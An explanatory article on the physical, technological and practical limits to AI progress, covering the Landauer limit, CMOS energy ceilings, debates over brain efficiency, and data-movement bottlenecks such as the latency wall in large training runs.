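# Physical and theoretical limits on AI progress, and the claims that conflict with them

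## What counts as a limit on AI progress

Artificial intelligence has improved quickly since the early 2010s, largely because companies have trained bigger models on more data with more and better chips. This growth cannot continue forever, and physicists, computer scientists and economists have proposed many limits on it, from the heat a computation must release to the years a utility needs to build a power line. People cite these limits to predict that AI will stall, or to show that some forecast must be wrong. But some limits are much stronger than others, and an argument that works for one often fails for another.

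A company might announce a program that can read any other program and always report correctly whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. A laboratory might plan a training run beyond the latency wall, the size at which signal delays alone make a run too long, and propose to solve the problem by buying more GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work). A developer might promise to open a data center next spring on a site where the utility cannot offer a grid connection.

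Alan Turing proved in 1936 that nobody can write the program-checker for any computer. The checker conflicts with a **theoretical limit**, a bound set by mathematics or physical law that no design can exceed. The laboratory has run into a **technology limit**, the most that one kind of design can achieve, in this case today's chips and training methods. More of the same chips will not help, but a different way of training might. The data center faces a **practical bottleneck**, a shortage of supply, money, time or permission that effort can relieve. Its developer can wait, pay for a new power line or put gas turbines on the site.

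In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, Markov (2014) sorts the limits on computer hardware more finely, into fundamental limits and limits of materials, devices, circuits and whole systems. He also separates loose limits, which are too far from present practice to matter, from tight ones. His example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Two calculations from basic physics put its end 150 and 600 years away, while the chip industry's roadmap put it 10 to 20 years away. The figures are compatible because the physicists were estimating a theoretical limit, and the industry was estimating when its technology and budgets could no longer sustain the doubling.

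### Units and terms

Most arguments about limits depend on amounts of computation, measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as a multiplication. The amounts are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs). Each OOM is a factor of ten, so three OOMs are a factor of 1,000.

Training compute is the total FLOP spent to train a model. According to an article in the magazine Asterisk on how hardware affects AI progress, it equals the training time multiplied by the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip and the utilization. Utilization is the share of peak arithmetic speed that a real workload achieves, and it stays well below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. For example, 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP a second, would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent utilization.

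A finished model also needs compute each time it runs, usually called inference compute, and it needs much more if it works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. A limit on training does not necessarily limit inference, since a company that can't train a larger model may still be able to run a million copies of the one it has.

Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the gain from better software, which lets the same chips do more. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for computation per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10, or one order of magnitude a year. They warn that each factor is uncertain, and cite one estimate of 6x a year for algorithmic efficiency, which would double the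 result.

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could build an even better successor. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the phrase for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI advances into months or less. A fast takeoff is a transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI within days, months or a very few years. Observers disagree about whether anything like this has begun. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, some see the start of Good's feedback loop in researchers' use of AI tools, while others consider it about as dramatic as the switch from paper to spreadsheets.

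### How the grades get mixed

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *exponential ai takeoff is a myth*, accepts that growth might continue for a long time before an ultimate limit stops it. It then places the actual ceiling near human knowledge, "give or take a magnitude", citing the slowing of Moore's law. But that slowing is a technology limit on one way of making chips. It can make progress slower or more expensive, but it doesn't show how human ability compares with what machines could reach.

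In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh points out that the speed of light and the uncertainties of quantum physics will constrain any thinking machine, and that no growth in computing power makes an undecidable problem decidable. He grants that there is no reason to suppose human intelligence is close to the limit, but sees little reason to suppose the limit is far above it either. His argument from physics therefore shows that a limit exists but not how high it is, so someone who expects a fast takeoff can accept all of it.

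Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake of assuming that progress will be easy because the theoretical limit is distant. Markov recalls that chip-industry forecasters once expected processors to run at 10 gigahertz by the 45-nanometer generation of chips, but actual processors ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz. A 2004 roadmap was also too optimistic in forecasting quantum computers with 50 physical qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) by 2012. Markov thinks the forecasters in both cases assumed solutions long before anyone had developed them. Fast processors produced too much heat, and Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz project in 2004 because the chip needed awkward cooling, even though the thermodynamic minimum was still orders of magnitude away.

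### Questions to ask of a claimed limit

Five questions settle most of what a claimed limit can and can't show:

- What quantity does the limit bound?
- How far away is the bound?
- How fast is the gap closing?
- What could substitute for the scarce thing?
- Does the claimed capability need to reach the bound at all?

The quantity that a limit bounds is easy to misidentify. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and the Abbe diffraction limit sets the smallest spot to which a lens can focus light of a given wavelength. For the 193-nanometer lasers in use, a calculation from this limit put the smallest feature at about 69 nanometers, which would have ruled out the 65-nanometer features of one chip generation. Markov recounts that manufacturers nevertheless used the same lasers for the generations from 45 down to 14 nanometers. They did so without violating the laws of optics, because the calculation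 assumed a mask that looked like the intended circuit, and engineers had learned to adjust the illumination and shift the edges of the mask until the blurred image had the shape they wanted.

People may also mistake a limit on one task for a limit on general ability. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh, points out that a program that has completely solved checkers cannot get any better at the game. This does not limit how well a program can do at chemistry.

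The distance to a limit is best measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs). Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), who are among those who take an intelligence explosion most seriously, estimate it in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* They state that progress from software, chip design and chip production will each level off. For software, they compare the roughly 10^24 FLOP that a human brain uses over a lifetime of learning with an assumed 10^29 FLOP to train a future model, which gives five OOMs of possible improvement. Better training data than people get, and better algorithms than evolution found, add another 4 to 12 by Davidson's estimate, for a total of 9 to 17 and a midpoint of 13. They describe the note as rough, and a range of eight OOMs is very wide, though even the low end is a factor of a billion. The estimate also excludes human constraints such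 as regulation, so it doesn't address concerns about practical bottlenecks.

If a quantity grows by a constant factor each year, the time it takes to reach a bound is

t = ln(gap) / ln(yearly growth factor)

where the gap is the bound divided by the present level and ln is the natural logarithm. A gap of 1,000 closes in 5 years at 4x a year and in about 20 years at 1.4x. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, offer a real case. They calculated that delays in moving data would start to lower utilization two OOMs above the largest training run of the day, while training compute was growing 4.2x a year. The formula gives 3.2 years, and they wrote "about three years".

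The growth factor usually matters more than the gap, and it is also less certain. Software efficiency growing at 3x a year would need 27 years to cover 13 OOMs. If AI made that progress ten times as fast, it would need less than three. Growth can also slow down. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, improvements in hardware and software shrink as each nears its ceiling. Under that assumption, the formula gives the earliest date the ceiling could be reached. The ceiling set by a practical bottleneck usually rises as people build more capacity, so the right growth factor is the growth of demand divided by the growth of supply. If demand for chips grew 4x a year and supply 1.4x, a thousandfold gap would close in between six and seven years.

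Much of the apparent disagreement about physics is disagreement about this one number. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially as it does now, thermodynamics and the Earth's finite capacity to absorb heat will become the main bottleneck on AI within decades. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the economic arguments, finds fundamental physical limits too remote to block explosive growth this century. It puts humanity's energy use at around 0.01 percent of the energy that reaches the Earth, so use could grow by a factor of 10,000 before equaling it. That would take about 465 years at 2 percent annual growth, or about 13 if energy use doubled every year. The two works could agree on every physical constant and still disagree about how long exponential growth will last and how much growth counts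 as enough.

Developers most often get past technology limits by substituting a different technology or method. The Asterisk article, written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, calculated that training compute could grow only threefold by 2030 if memory speed kept improving at its old slow rate and developers refused to let the time spent moving data more than double. It described the result as "getting GPT-5 in 2040". It also listed ways around the limit, including stacked memory and algorithms that fetch data less often. Version numbers are a crude measure of compute, but the scenario has clearly not come true, since by September 2026 Chan and colleagues were discussing which research tasks GPT-6 still fails.

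Economists frame the same question as how easily one input can replace another, which they call the elasticity of substitution. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which examines the candidates (human researchers, compute for experiments, and data), the answer depends on how complementary they are. If AI agents can do only some parts of the research process, a shortage of people for the remaining parts can hold up the whole process, however many agents there are. Genewein and colleagues likewise pair each bottleneck they list with a possible remedy, such as synthetic data (training data that models produce) for a shortage of human text, but they leave open whether the remedies will be strong enough. No substitute can get around a theoretical limit, so people can at most pursue a different goal that the limit does not rule out.

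A limit can rule out one goal but leave open a different one, which is often all that people need. Turing's result rules out a checker that works on every program, but Markov notes that software developers check particular programs whenever they review each other's code. Genewein and colleagues list the fundamental limits on even a superintelligent machine, including the speed of light and the limits of computability, but concede that the list does not easily show whether such a machine could, for instance, "cure" ageing. Ruling that out would require showing that a cure needs a computation or measurement beyond one of those limits.

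A limit can therefore be real and still have no bearing on a given claim. The review of explosive growth puts the physical limit on computation on Earth alone at about 10^40 FLOP a year. At its estimate of 10^23 FLOP a year for one human brain, that is enough to run 10^17 virtual workers. Even if the estimate for the brain were wrong by several orders of magnitude, the limit would still be far above human level.

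Soft limits can be decisive while they last. Suppose two companies are in a race that will end in two years, and one of them faces a five-year queue for a grid connection. No law of nature is involved and money would eventually clear the queue, but the company can lose the race while it waits. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that power, cooling and data-center construction may constrain the systems developers can deploy well before any fundamental limit on computation becomes relevant. How much the queue hurts depends on what the company could do without the new site. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a developer can put an improved model to work on its existing chips almost at once, whereas better hardware usually has to wait years for factories and construction. The queue would slow software research too if that research needs more compute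 for experiments to keep accelerating, and they find the evidence on this mixed.

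## The energy a computation must use

A chip turns practically all the electricity it draws into heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that physics sets a minimum for part of this heat, and that the minimum depends on how much information the computation destroys. This Landauer limit is a true theoretical limit, but present chips use far more energy than it requires. Their technology will probably stop improving long before it reaches the limit, which people often cite as the point where gains in efficiency must end.

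### The Landauer limit

An operation is logically irreversible if its output does not determine its input. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. Resetting a bit to 0 is the simplest case, since the result is the same whatever the bit held before.

Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, derive the cost of a reset from the second law of thermodynamics. A memory that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. After the reset only one state is possible, so its entropy is zero. Total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2, and at temperature T they gain it as heat:

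Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 K, about room temperature, the minimum energy to erase a bit, kT ln 2, is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. One joule is therefore enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is kT without the factor of ln 2. The slip hardly matters for an estimate intended to be accurate to an order of magnitude.

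Physicists could not test the principle for half a century. In 2012, Bérut and colleagues tested it with a single silica bead, two micrometers across, suspended in water. A laser that jumped rapidly between two spots held the bead at one or the other, and the two positions stood for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the energy barrier between the spots, moved the cell so that the water dragged the bead toward 0 wherever it had started, and raised the barrier again. They repeated this a few hundred times at each setting. As they made the cycles longer, the average heat released settled at the Landauer value.

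The bead ended up in the intended place at most about 95 percent of the time, because it could still escape while the barrier was rising. Incomplete erasure requires less energy, with a minimum of about 0.49 kT at 95 percent success instead of 0.69 kT for complete erasure. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014) pointed out in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* that the first test had involved only partial erasure, and they built a more precise one. Other groups have since approached the limit with electrical circuits, nanomagnets and quantum systems.

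An erasure must be slow to come close to the Landauer limit. In *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) used a tiny vibrating cantilever as their bit. Slow erasures came within 1 percent of the limit, but for faster ones the extra energy grew in proportion to 1/duration. Their fit implies that an erasure lasting ten vibration periods uses about 1.1 kT, some 60 percent above the minimum. At still higher speeds, heat could not escape fast enough and the memory warmed up, which changed the relation between speed and energy use.

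### The ceiling for present chips

Nearly all computer chips use a transistor technology called CMOS. Switching one CMOS gate takes between 10^-16 and 10^-13 joules, at least 35,000 times the Landauer limit. Ho and colleagues estimated how far engineers could reduce this energy while still using CMOS. They considered arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, because low precision saves energy and developers can train neural networks at 8 or even 4 bits.

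Their model adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them. It uses these ranges:

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | Landauer limit plus a margin for reliability |
| Transistors switched per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | A 4-bit multiplier, with few or many supporting circuits |
| Wires charged per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | One for each switched transistor |
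| Wire capacitance | 0.2 to 2 pF/cm | The upper figure is today's value |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the spacing of future transistors |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | Today's chips use about 0.7 V |

The transistor estimate starts from a published design for a 4-bit multiplier, which needs roughly 300 transistors. Typically about a tenth of them switch each cycle, which gives the low figure of 30. The high figure allows ten times as many transistors for control and other overheads, and assumes few are idle. Multiplying by the energy per switch gives a ceiling between 3.3 × 10^14 and 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP per joule, counting only the transistors.

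A wire also costs energy because it forms a capacitor with the conductors around it. Every time the signal changes, the chip has to charge or discharge that capacitor:

energy per FLOP = capacitance per unit length × wire length × number of wires × voltage²

Multiplying the ranges in the table gives between 2.4 × 10^13 and 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues report 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18, but the upper figure looks like another error, since they use 10^19 when they discuss leakage.

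Leakage is the current that seeps through transistors when they are switched off. Engineers in the early 2000s expected it to become the largest use of power on a chip, but a new transistor shape, the FinFET, cut it by orders of magnitude. At the lowest leakage Ho and colleagues consider feasible, a chip with 80 billion transistors would lose at most a few hundred-thousandths of a watt to leakage, so they leave it out.

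In today's chips, the wires probably use most of the energy. The power a transistor uses falls with the square of its size, but the capacitance of a centimeter of wire hardly depends on how thin the wire is, and it has stayed near 2 pF since at least 2007. The total length of wire on a chip has also grown to kilometers. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit operation uses about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), while sending a single bit across the chip uses 600 and fetching one from memory uses 5,000. Moving data also causes delays, which limit AI training separately.

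At the estimated efficiency limit, wires need not use most of the energy. The midpoints of the ranges give about 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP per joule for wires and 1.9 × 10^16 for transistors. The two figures are this close because of a generous assumption in the model, that wires are as short as those inside an arithmetic unit. A real AI workload also has to fetch data from memory, so it would fall short of the estimate unless designers found a way to make those fetches use almost no energy.

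Ho and colleagues drew many random values from the ranges and calculated the total each time. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit FLOP per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. A 16-bit multiplication takes about 16 times the work of a 4-bit one, so this ceiling is equivalent to 2.9 × 10^14 sixteen-bit FLOP per joule. That is 207 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, which achieved about 1.4 × 10^12 sixteen-bit FLOP per joule. One standard deviation either way gives a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times. Without the adjustment for operation size, the ratio would be about 3,400.

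A limit on energy efficiency sets a minimum price for computing, however cheap chips become. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for 10^29 sixteen-bit FLOP would cost about $2 billion on H100s and about $10 million at the efficiency limit, even if the chips were never idle and cooling were free.

The ceiling is a technology limit. It covers digital chips that keep memory and logic separate, represent data with electric charge and throw away the stored energy each time they switch. Ho and colleagues exclude analog chips, optical connections, computing inside memory and carbon nanotube wires. Any of these might exceed the ceiling, but each would first have to work reliably in large numbers at an acceptable price.

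### How long the gains can last

Davidson and colleagues convert the Landauer limit directly into FLOP per joule, without considering the details of chip design. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes two of them and produces one, so it loses at least 8 bits. Allowing a little for intermediate steps, they count 10 erasures per operation. They round the number of erasures possible per joule to 3 × 10^20, which gives 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. They put present chips at about 10^13, roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude lower.

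Ten erasures per operation is an optimistic count. An ordinary 8-bit multiplier has 64 AND gates in addition to its adders, and it overwrites their outputs in every cycle. If a design erased several hundred bits per operation, the gap would shrink by about one and a half OOMs, to around five.

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year. At that rate, the 207-fold gap closes in about 16 years, or around 2039 counting from the chips of 2023. The gap of 6.5 OOMs closes in about 45 years, or around 2070 counting from the chips of 2025. The uncertainty in the CMOS estimate alone widens the 16 years to a range of about 11 to 21. Ho and colleagues also cite a slower trend, a doubling every 2.7 years, at which the 207-fold gap would last until the mid-2040s.

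These dates would be later if progress slowed near the ceiling and earlier if research sped up. The CMOS ceiling is still close enough to matter for plans that extend into the 2040s, while the Landauer limit is much less urgent.

### Reversible and thermodynamic computing

The Landauer limit applies only to computations that erase information, and a computation can avoid erasing any. Charles Bennett, also of IBM, showed how in 1973. The computer first runs the program and keeps a record of every intermediate step. It copies the answer into blank memory, then runs the program backwards, which undoes the record one step at a time until only the input and the answer remain. This method takes about twice as many steps as running the program once, and it needs extra memory to hold the record.

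The hardware has to be reversible too. An ordinary CMOS circuit connects a wire abruptly to the power supply and later dumps the charge, so it loses the stored energy as heat. An adiabatic circuit raises and lowers the voltage gradually and recovers most of that energy. An operation that takes twice as long wastes about half as much energy, but doing the same work per second then requires twice as many circuits.

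In 2023, slowing a chip to save energy made little financial sense. Ho and colleagues note that an H100 sold for about $30,000 and used about $3,000 of electricity in five years. Halving its speed to halve its energy per operation would save about $1,500 of electricity for the same work but require a second $30,000 chip. Ho and colleagues add that power costs are becoming comparable to the cost of manufacturing the chip, so the trade would look better if chips sold at a smaller markup.

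The principle has experimental support. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers moved charge across a resistor without erasing any known information, and the energy lost was much less than kT ln 2. Building a working processor is much harder, because its designers must also keep signals synchronized while they ramp up and down, protect them from noise, and build a power supply that recovers energy without wasting it elsewhere.

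Some companies now propose reversible chips for AI. Others are developing thermodynamic chips, which use thermal noise as a source of random numbers. An ordinary chip uses energy to suppress this noise, then uses more to compute artificial randomness for programs that need it. A thermodynamic chip could save energy on both if the task consists of drawing random samples, but the Landauer limit still applies when it erases the results.

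The useful evidence for either kind of chip is a measurement of the energy the whole system uses on a complete task. A circuit block can recover most of its own energy while the clock and memory around it use more than it saves. A large saving in a simulation may also disappear once someone builds the device. A comparison with a GPU means little if the GPU runs a method poorly suited to it.

### Bounds farther out

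Physics also limits how fast matter can compute and how much information it can store. Under the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a system containing energy E can pass through at most 4E/h distinguishable states a second, where h is Planck's constant. That is about 6 × 10^33 a second for each joule. E includes the energy of the system's mass, and it need not turn into heat. Bremermann's limit, an earlier estimate of the same kind, is about 10^50 bits a second per kilogram. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a sphere can hold, given its radius and the energy inside it.

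In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd applied such bounds to an imaginary laptop with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one liter. It could perform about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, but only by converting all its mass into energy, which would make it resemble a thermonuclear explosion. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, some 35 OOMs fewer. Heat and wiring will stop chip designers long before they reach any of these bounds.

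### How the brain compares

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. In a 2020 report, Joe Carlsmith gave a central estimate of 10^15 FLOP a second for the computing power needed to match it. That works out to 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, about five times the figure Davidson and colleagues use for present chips. The comparison is loose because Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough to model the brain well. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* stressed that this differs from how much computation the brain does or how efficiently it does it.

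The brain's advantage looks much larger when the comparison includes learning. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) points out that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems need. Most of this difference probably comes from the amount of computation. The future model that Davidson and colleagues assume takes 100,000 times as many FLOP to train as a human lifetime of learning. At present efficiency, it would also use five times as much energy per FLOP, so training it would take about 500,000 times the energy the brain uses.

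Whether hardware could do much better than the brain is a separate question, and a long dispute about it took place on the forum LessWrong. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who was arguing against a fast takeoff, claimed in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about one OOM of the energy limit for its size. He reached this in three steps:

- A bit that costs only kT ln 2, about 0.02 electronvolts, is useless because it flips at random half the time. A reliable one needs closer to 1 electronvolt.
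- A signal must pay for a bit at every nanometer or so of wire, which comes to roughly 100 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, close to what real chips use.
- Synapses, the connections between neurons, do analog arithmetic with many charged particles at once. A multiplication with 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 of them.

For the whole brain, these energy requirements give a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt for the wiring and about the same for the synapses. Cannell estimates that the brain actually uses 10 watts.

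A user writing as DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that a reliable bit does need a high energy barrier, but the energy that holds the bit in place need not turn into heat. In principle, a machine can recover all of it except kT ln 2. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. A computer also need not multiply in analog. DaemonicSigil put the minimum for a digital 8-bit multiplication below 0.32 electronvolts, compared with roughly 6,000 by Cannell's method.

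Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which, like brains, lose the energy of a bit whenever they erase it. He agreed that he should have written "limits for conventional computation". In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* he applied the distinction to the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Cannell accepts that a fully reversible computer might achieve such a gain, but expects it to be much larger, slower or more sensitive to noise. DaemonicSigil is right about the theoretical limit, which leaves Cannell with a claim about a technology limit.

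Wires pose a problem even for that narrower claim. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, the physicist Steven Byrnes attributes their high energy use to a mismatch in voltage. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal on a wire would stand out from the noise at about 0.7 millivolts. Chips use the higher voltage for both, and because energy grows with the square of voltage, they use roughly half a million times more energy on the wires than they need to. Tiny voltage converters or a different kind of switch could in principle let the wires run at the lower voltage. Byrnes calls this "very hard but not impossible" and doesn't expect it soon.

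His model also predicts roughly the wire losses measured in real chips, so Cannell's evidence that his own model matches real chips does not favor Cannell's model. Byrnes rejects treating a wire as a row of separate bits, each copied to the next, because the voltage on a wire a tenth of a millimeter long rises everywhere almost simultaneously.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who was initially sympathetic to Cannell, offered a prize for checking the argument. In his announcement, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, he found the appeal to reversible computing unconvincing. But Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the CMOS estimate, suggested testing the wire bound on an ordinary cable, and another entrant calculated that 100 meters of thick coaxial cable loses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, 200 times less than the lowest figure Cannell allows. Such a cable would not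 fit on a chip, but a law of physics would have to hold for it too. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Gietelink Oldenziel, who describes himself as a layman on the subject, wrote that he had become much more skeptical and that the model of the wire was probably invalid.

Specialists had expressed similar doubts earlier. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel, a physicist, thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near the Landauer limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, who studies the thermodynamics of computation, expected a neuron to use far more energy than the limit when sending one bit, but he considered some processes in cells, such as making proteins, very efficient.

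Using Carlsmith's figure for the brain, the Landauer estimate by Davidson and colleagues is about 600,000 times the brain's energy efficiency. The CMOS ceiling is only about 90 times the brain's efficiency if the brain's operations are counted as 4-bit, and both numbers in that ratio could be wrong by a factor of ten. So Cannell may be roughly right that conventional chips cannot beat the brain's energy efficiency by many orders of magnitude, even though his derivation of the limit fails.

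## Moving data inside and between chips

Moving data takes time as well as energy. If a chip can multiply numbers faster than its memory can deliver them, the chip sits idle part of the time. When thousands of chips train one model, they also have to exchange results, which takes a growing share of the time as the run gets larger.

### Memory bandwidth

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, which are grids of numbers. To multiply two matrices with d rows and d columns, a chip performs about 2d³ FLOP but needs to move only 3d² numbers, because it reads two matrices and writes one. The arithmetic per number moved is therefore proportional to d. If the matrices are too small, the chip finishes its arithmetic before memory can deliver more numbers, and has to wait.

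The H100 can do about 10^15 multiply-and-add steps a second on 8-bit numbers, while its main memory can move 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph divide the first figure by the second and get 299 steps per byte. A calculation must do at least that many steps for each byte moved to run the chip at full speed. Multiplying two square matrices reaches that ratio when each has about 896 rows and columns. With half as many rows and columns, memory would limit the chip to half its peak speed even with perfect software.

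Large models use matrices many thousands of numbers wide, which developers have to split up to share the work among chips. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, a model should train on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each of its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore needs ten times as many tokens and a hundred times the training compute. To finish in the same time, its developers need about a hundred times as many chips, and each chip gets a smaller piece of every multiplication.

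Distance adds a further delay. The H100's clock ticks about 1.9 billion times a second, and light travels 16 cm between ticks. Even at the speed of light, a signal to a chip ten meters away takes more than 60 clock cycles.

### Four ways to share the work

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a shorter account of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's work, describes four ways to divide a training run. In the table below, a batch is the group of tokens a model processes before updating its parameters.

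| Method | What the GPUs divide | What they must exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The tokens in a batch | Proposed changes to all the parameters, once per update |
| Pipeline parallelism | The layers of the model | Intermediate results, wherever one GPU's layers end and the next one's begin |
| Tensor parallelism | The matrices within a layer | Partial results, after every one or two multiplications |
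| Expert parallelism | The "experts", alternative sub-networks within a layer | Each token's intermediate results, on the way to its expert and back |

Tensor parallelism requires the most frequent exchanges, so developers usually keep it within a group of GPUs that share very fast links, such as Nvidia's NVLink. Pipeline parallelism moves much less data but can leave GPUs idle, because the last GPU in the line has nothing to do until the first results reach it. To shorten the wait, developers split the batch into microbatches and send them through one after another. With P stages and m microbatches, a simple schedule leaves each GPU idle for this share of the time:

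(P − 1) / (P − 1 + m)

A pipeline with eight stages and eight microbatches is idle 47 percent of the time, and using 32 microbatches reduces that to 18 percent. But using more microbatches makes the matrices smaller, which brings back the memory problem. Newer schedules can fill almost all of the idle time, but they still need about twice as many microbatches as stages.

Each method creates more traffic the more ways it splits the work. Developers combine the methods because the splits multiply to give the number of GPUs in the cluster, so each method can split the work fewer ways. Falcon-180B's developers, who released the language model in 2023, split the batch 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the matrices 8 ways, which let them use 4,096 GPUs (64 × 8 × 8).

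### The latency wall

Some training work can't be split between chips because it has to happen in order. Each update starts from the parameters that the previous update produced, and within an update, each layer needs the output of the layer before it. These two sequences set a minimum training time.

Suppose a model has N parameters and trains on 20N tokens in batches of B tokens. It needs 20N/B updates. If the whole run must finish in a time t_train, each update can take at most

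t_train × B / (20N)

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count two matrix multiplications per layer on the way forward through the model and two on the way back, when it works out how to change its parameters. Each one takes at least a time t_latency, however little arithmetic it involves. An update therefore takes at least 4 × layers × t_latency. Since this must fit into the time available,

N ≤ t_train × B / (80 × layers × t_latency)

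In Epoch AI's example, the run lasts three months (7.8 million seconds), the batch has 4 million tokens, the model has 120 layers and the delay is 9 microseconds. The top of the fraction is 3.1 × 10^13 and the bottom is 0.086, so N can be at most 3.6 × 10^14, or roughly 400 trillion parameters. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the total is 120N², or about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. The run would have nearly two billion updates of about four milliseconds each. Adding chips would not raise this limit, because none of the four quantities in the formula depends on the number of chips.

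The wall is a technology limit because engineers and researchers can change these quantities. The 9 microseconds have two parts. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a delay of about 4.5 microseconds inside a GPU for even a tiny multiplication, and the network adds a similar delay. Light travels 2.7 kilometers in 9 microseconds, so most of the delay comes from overhead in chips, software and switches. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider a tenfold reduction about the most that anything like present technology could achieve. Because training compute depends on the square of N, that reduction would raise the wall a hundredfold. Light would then have time to travel only 270 meters, about the length of a large building, and the physical size of the cluster would start to matter.

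Training for nine months instead of three would also help, raising the wall ninefold to nearly 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Fewer layers or larger batches would raise it too, if researchers found a way to train models with them. Training on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter would also avoid the wall, but the model would gain less from each FLOP.

### The softer limit

As training runs grow, limited bandwidth leaves chips idle more of the time, long before the runs reach the latency wall. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated many ways of dividing a three-month run among GPUs to find the run size at which utilization falls below 80 percent of what a single GPU can sustain. For clusters of H100s, this happens at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, or a model with about 15 trillion parameters.

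For the A100, the H100's slower predecessor, they found a slightly higher limit of 3 × 10^28. From the A100 to the H100, Nvidia roughly tripled the arithmetic speed of each eight-GPU machine but only doubled its memory and network bandwidth, so the newer chips run short of data sooner.

This is a technology limit too, and a company can pay to exceed it. Adding GPUs still speeds up training, but by less and less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggest that utilization might be inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of GPUs, so eight times as many GPUs would do four times the work. They also point out that a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices, so money might run out before the chips become too inefficient.

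If NVLink could join any number of H100s, the limit would rise to 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Cutting all delays tenfold as well would raise it to 5 × 10^31 FLOP. With the shorter delays but not the faster network, it would be only 10^29 FLOP.

Larger batches may help more, because they let more GPUs work side by side and reduce the number of updates. Their usefulness has a limit, known as the critical batch size. A model estimates from each batch how to change its parameters, and a small batch gives a noisy estimate. More tokens improve the estimate, but past a certain point it is already good enough. In a formula that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph take from earlier work, the progress from one update is

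greatest possible progress / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

A training step with a batch of the critical size makes half the greatest possible progress, while a step with a batch ten times that size makes 91 percent of it but takes ten times as much computation.

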